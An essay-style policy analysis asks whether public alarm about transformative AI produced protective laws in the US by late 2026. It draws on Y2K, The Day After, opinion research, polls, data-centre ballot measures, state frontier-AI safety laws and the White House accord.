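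More drastic measures have higher thresholds. If halting AI development cost 10 instead of 1 and prevented the same loss of 50, the threshold would be 20 per cent. A person who put the risk at 10 per cent could then consistently support the hospital drill and oppose the halt. The rule is less useful for human extinction, since people disagree so much about how large that loss would be.

### Y2K

Preparation for the year 2000 worked so well that many people concluded the warnings had been false. To save memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate. The fault was real, and in 1997 a Michigan grocer went to court because its new tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem.

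On 1 January 2000 the lights stayed on and planes kept flying, but some computers failed. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Four women it had wrongly classed as low-risk gave birth to babies with the condition.

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money was wasted, because countries and organisations that did little also had few problems. Defenders of the effort replied that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software suppliers had already made for others. Both sides may be partly right, since banks could have needed their repairs while many smaller firms did not. Settling the question would have required a randomised comparison of repaired and unrepaired systems.

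Y2K was much easier to prepare for than transformative AI. Everyone knew the date and the fault, and a company could test its own computers by setting their clocks forward. A company that did nothing would suffer the consequences itself, so its managers had a reason to act even if voters paid no attention. If an AI company loses control of a model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. Public pressure therefore matters more for AI than it did for Y2K.

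### From a message to a demand

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns can make an issue more salient and so create "policy demand". For a message to protect anyone this way, people have to notice it, demand something because of it, and get lawmakers to act, and the resulting policy has to work. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), independent of the others, only about 24 messages in 100 would lead to protection. A campaign can therefore be likely to succeed at each step and still usually fail overall.

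Messages sometimes get attention. In the experiment by King, Schneer and White, news stories led Americans to post more about the subjects covered. But the warnings of 2023 hardly increased online searches for "AI extinction".

It is harder to show that public attention leads people to demand action. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with changing opinion and policy, but studies of its effect have reached conflicting conclusions.

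William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in their opinions on nuclear arms. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman questioned the same people before and after, and found that the film and its publicity affected how much people thought about nuclear war more than which policies they wanted. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak reported a stronger effect, with viewers more willing to take part in anti-nuclear activities.

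The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Viewers can become more willing to join a march without changing their minds about missiles. Many Americans also had firm views before the film aired. Up to a million people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives had passed a resolution for a nuclear freeze in May 1983. Immediately after the film, Secretary of State George Shultz assured viewers in an ABC interview that American policy was meant to prevent such a war.

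President Reagan saw *The Day After* before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. Two days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament voted to accept new American nuclear missiles. Four years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that abolished missiles of that class. The film may have contributed to the treaty, but its effect is impossible to separate from everything else that happened in those four years, including Gorbachev's rise to power. If it did contribute, it may have done so by influencing Reagan rather than public opinion.

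### From a demand to protection

Lawmakers respond more to public opinion on salient issues. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 changes in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. This was most common when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. In some of these cases, events may have changed both opinion and policy.

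Even popular policies often fail to become law. In a 2012 study of 39 policies across the American states, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average citizens had little influence on national policy after accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted. Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class want the same thing on most questions, so it is hard to separate the influence of the two groups.

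Gun control shows that intense public attention isn't always enough to change federal law. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. In April 2013 a proposal to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. Several states passed stricter laws that year.

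Politicians also have little reason to fund preparation. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on natural disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness saved an estimated 15 dollars in later damage. A politician who prevents a disaster has the same problem as the people who repaired computers before 2000, because voters don't see what would otherwise have happened.

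### What Americans wanted in 2026

Most Americans wanted slower AI development and more control over it. In the AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Boston 25 News reported that 8 in 10 considered it highly important for the government to ensure human control of AI and to protect workers, while only about half said the same about promoting innovation and slightly fewer about competing with China.

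In CBS News' September poll, very few people thought AI development should stop completely. Respondents wanted companies and the government to manage AI together, and more of them wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

Americans were less united on the race with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June, 43 per cent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent considered it not too or not at all important. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 per cent thought it was that important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. A politician who promises to slow AI may therefore have to reassure older voters about China.

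Voters could not easily choose a party based on these wishes. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Ballot measures and state laws partly avoided this problem.

### What they got

| Measure | Date | Deals with transformative AI? | Result of public attention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | September 2025 to July 2026 | Yes, including loss of control | Mostly not |
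| California's laws on AI auditors | Autumn 2026 | Yes, but outside evaluation is voluntary | Partly |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Yes, but it is voluntary | Probably in part |
| Local measures on data centres | November 2026 | Hardly | Yes |

Public attention contributed most to the data-centre measures. On 3 November voters in ten states decided on 41 local proposals and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). More than half of the proposals began as citizens' initiatives, so voters didn't have to wait for politicians to take up the issue. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

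The measures varied, and many only limited data centres, although The New Republic said in the headline of *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) that all ten states voted to ban them. The Cato Institute pointed out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. A typical measure in the Midwest applied to facilities that need more than 25 megawatts. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

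These limits respond to worries about electricity, water and land, and will do little to slow AI. The consultancy Rystad Energy forecasts in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) that even if pauses on new permits lasted an extra year, the United States would have 170 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a reduction of 4 per cent. It expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030. The forecast could be wrong, especially if more states impose bans, but companies have already started building about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028.

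New Mexico shows how quickly politicians can respond. When four state legislators proposed a pause on large data centres in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). In September Deb Haaland made a pause part of her campaign for governor, and she won. Nathan Small, an early backer of a huge AI data-centre project in the state, now supports a pause after hearing from constituents about electricity prices and water. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original four, fears that these new supporters will weaken the rules that follow, in which case a popular policy would not bring real protection.

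### Laws that came before the alarm

The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with transformative AI much more directly. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and put the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that all three define a catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or similar crime, or a model that evades human control.

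Large companies must publish how they manage such risks. In Illinois, they must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to pay for an independent audit every year. California's law protects whistleblowers and lets members of the public report incidents too, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

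The timing suggests that public attention was not the main cause. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2025, when few Americans considered AI a political priority. The governor of Illinois signed his state's law on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported the Illinois bill and that it passed the state House unanimously. This fits research suggesting that companies and experts have more influence than the public on issues of low salience. Still, AI was already rising among voters' priorities that spring, which may have helped in Illinois. One sponsor also pointed to real incidents, including an attack on a water utility that involved AI.

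The laws may protect less than their definitions suggest. In Illinois, the fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger fine is under 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for any company in the large category. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois law, noted that the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety plan. A company can therefore follow a poor plan and still release a dangerous model.

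In the autumn California enacted SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system for independent organisations to assess AI systems. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, traced the law to a recommendation by the governor's expert panel. According to CIO Dive, McNerney also said that AI needed more oversight as the public learned about the risks. Both expert advice and public attention could therefore have contributed to the law.

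### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord says only that legislation may make sense "over time".

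Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they can't easily check whether the auditor sees everything that matters.

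Public attention probably contributed to the accord, which came in the month when employees' warnings and calls for a slowdown filled the news. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so they gave up little by signing. The accord may also have reduced the pressure for a law by letting the government say it had acted. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House thought better captured the technology's promise. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 9 per cent of respondents preferred the new term and 53 per cent the old one.

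The measures in the table mostly restrict buildings or make companies monitor their own models. None of them helps workers whom AI replaces, although Americans considered protecting workers about as important as keeping AI under human control. None of them pays for hospitals to practise working without computers, either.

### After the election

*'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that in late September Congress seemed unlikely to act on AI before the election, except perhaps by passing a weak measure on electricity costs. The Democrats then won both chambers. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that 78 per cent of the winning congressional candidates it had analysed by 4 November supported regulating or restricting data centres. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments,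 and their leaders in those states said they wanted tougher rules on data centres' energy and water use, according to *AI's blue state reckoning is growing* (Hem, 2026).

Some of the activity in Washington concerns transformative AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety group. They plan to quickly identify the causes of AI malfunctions and inform Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June, would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now adding rules for AI that helps build new AI.

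Some of this has causes other than public attention. Congress's push for tighter chip export controls, for example, gained strength from a scandal over the chip maker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese spy. But Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and the states had put pressure on Congress. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, which carried her remarks, also reported that lawmakers had not agreed on what such a law should contain.

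Any law would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, as the Cato Institute pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, normally 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Cato Institute welcomes this obstacle, partly because it fears that a president who could shut down AI models would use that power against companies he disliked. It wants a precise definition of catastrophic risk and a judge to review any shutdown.

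So far, only a bill on a more familiar subject has received that kind of support. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres. The vote was procedural, and senators can still change their minds. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November.
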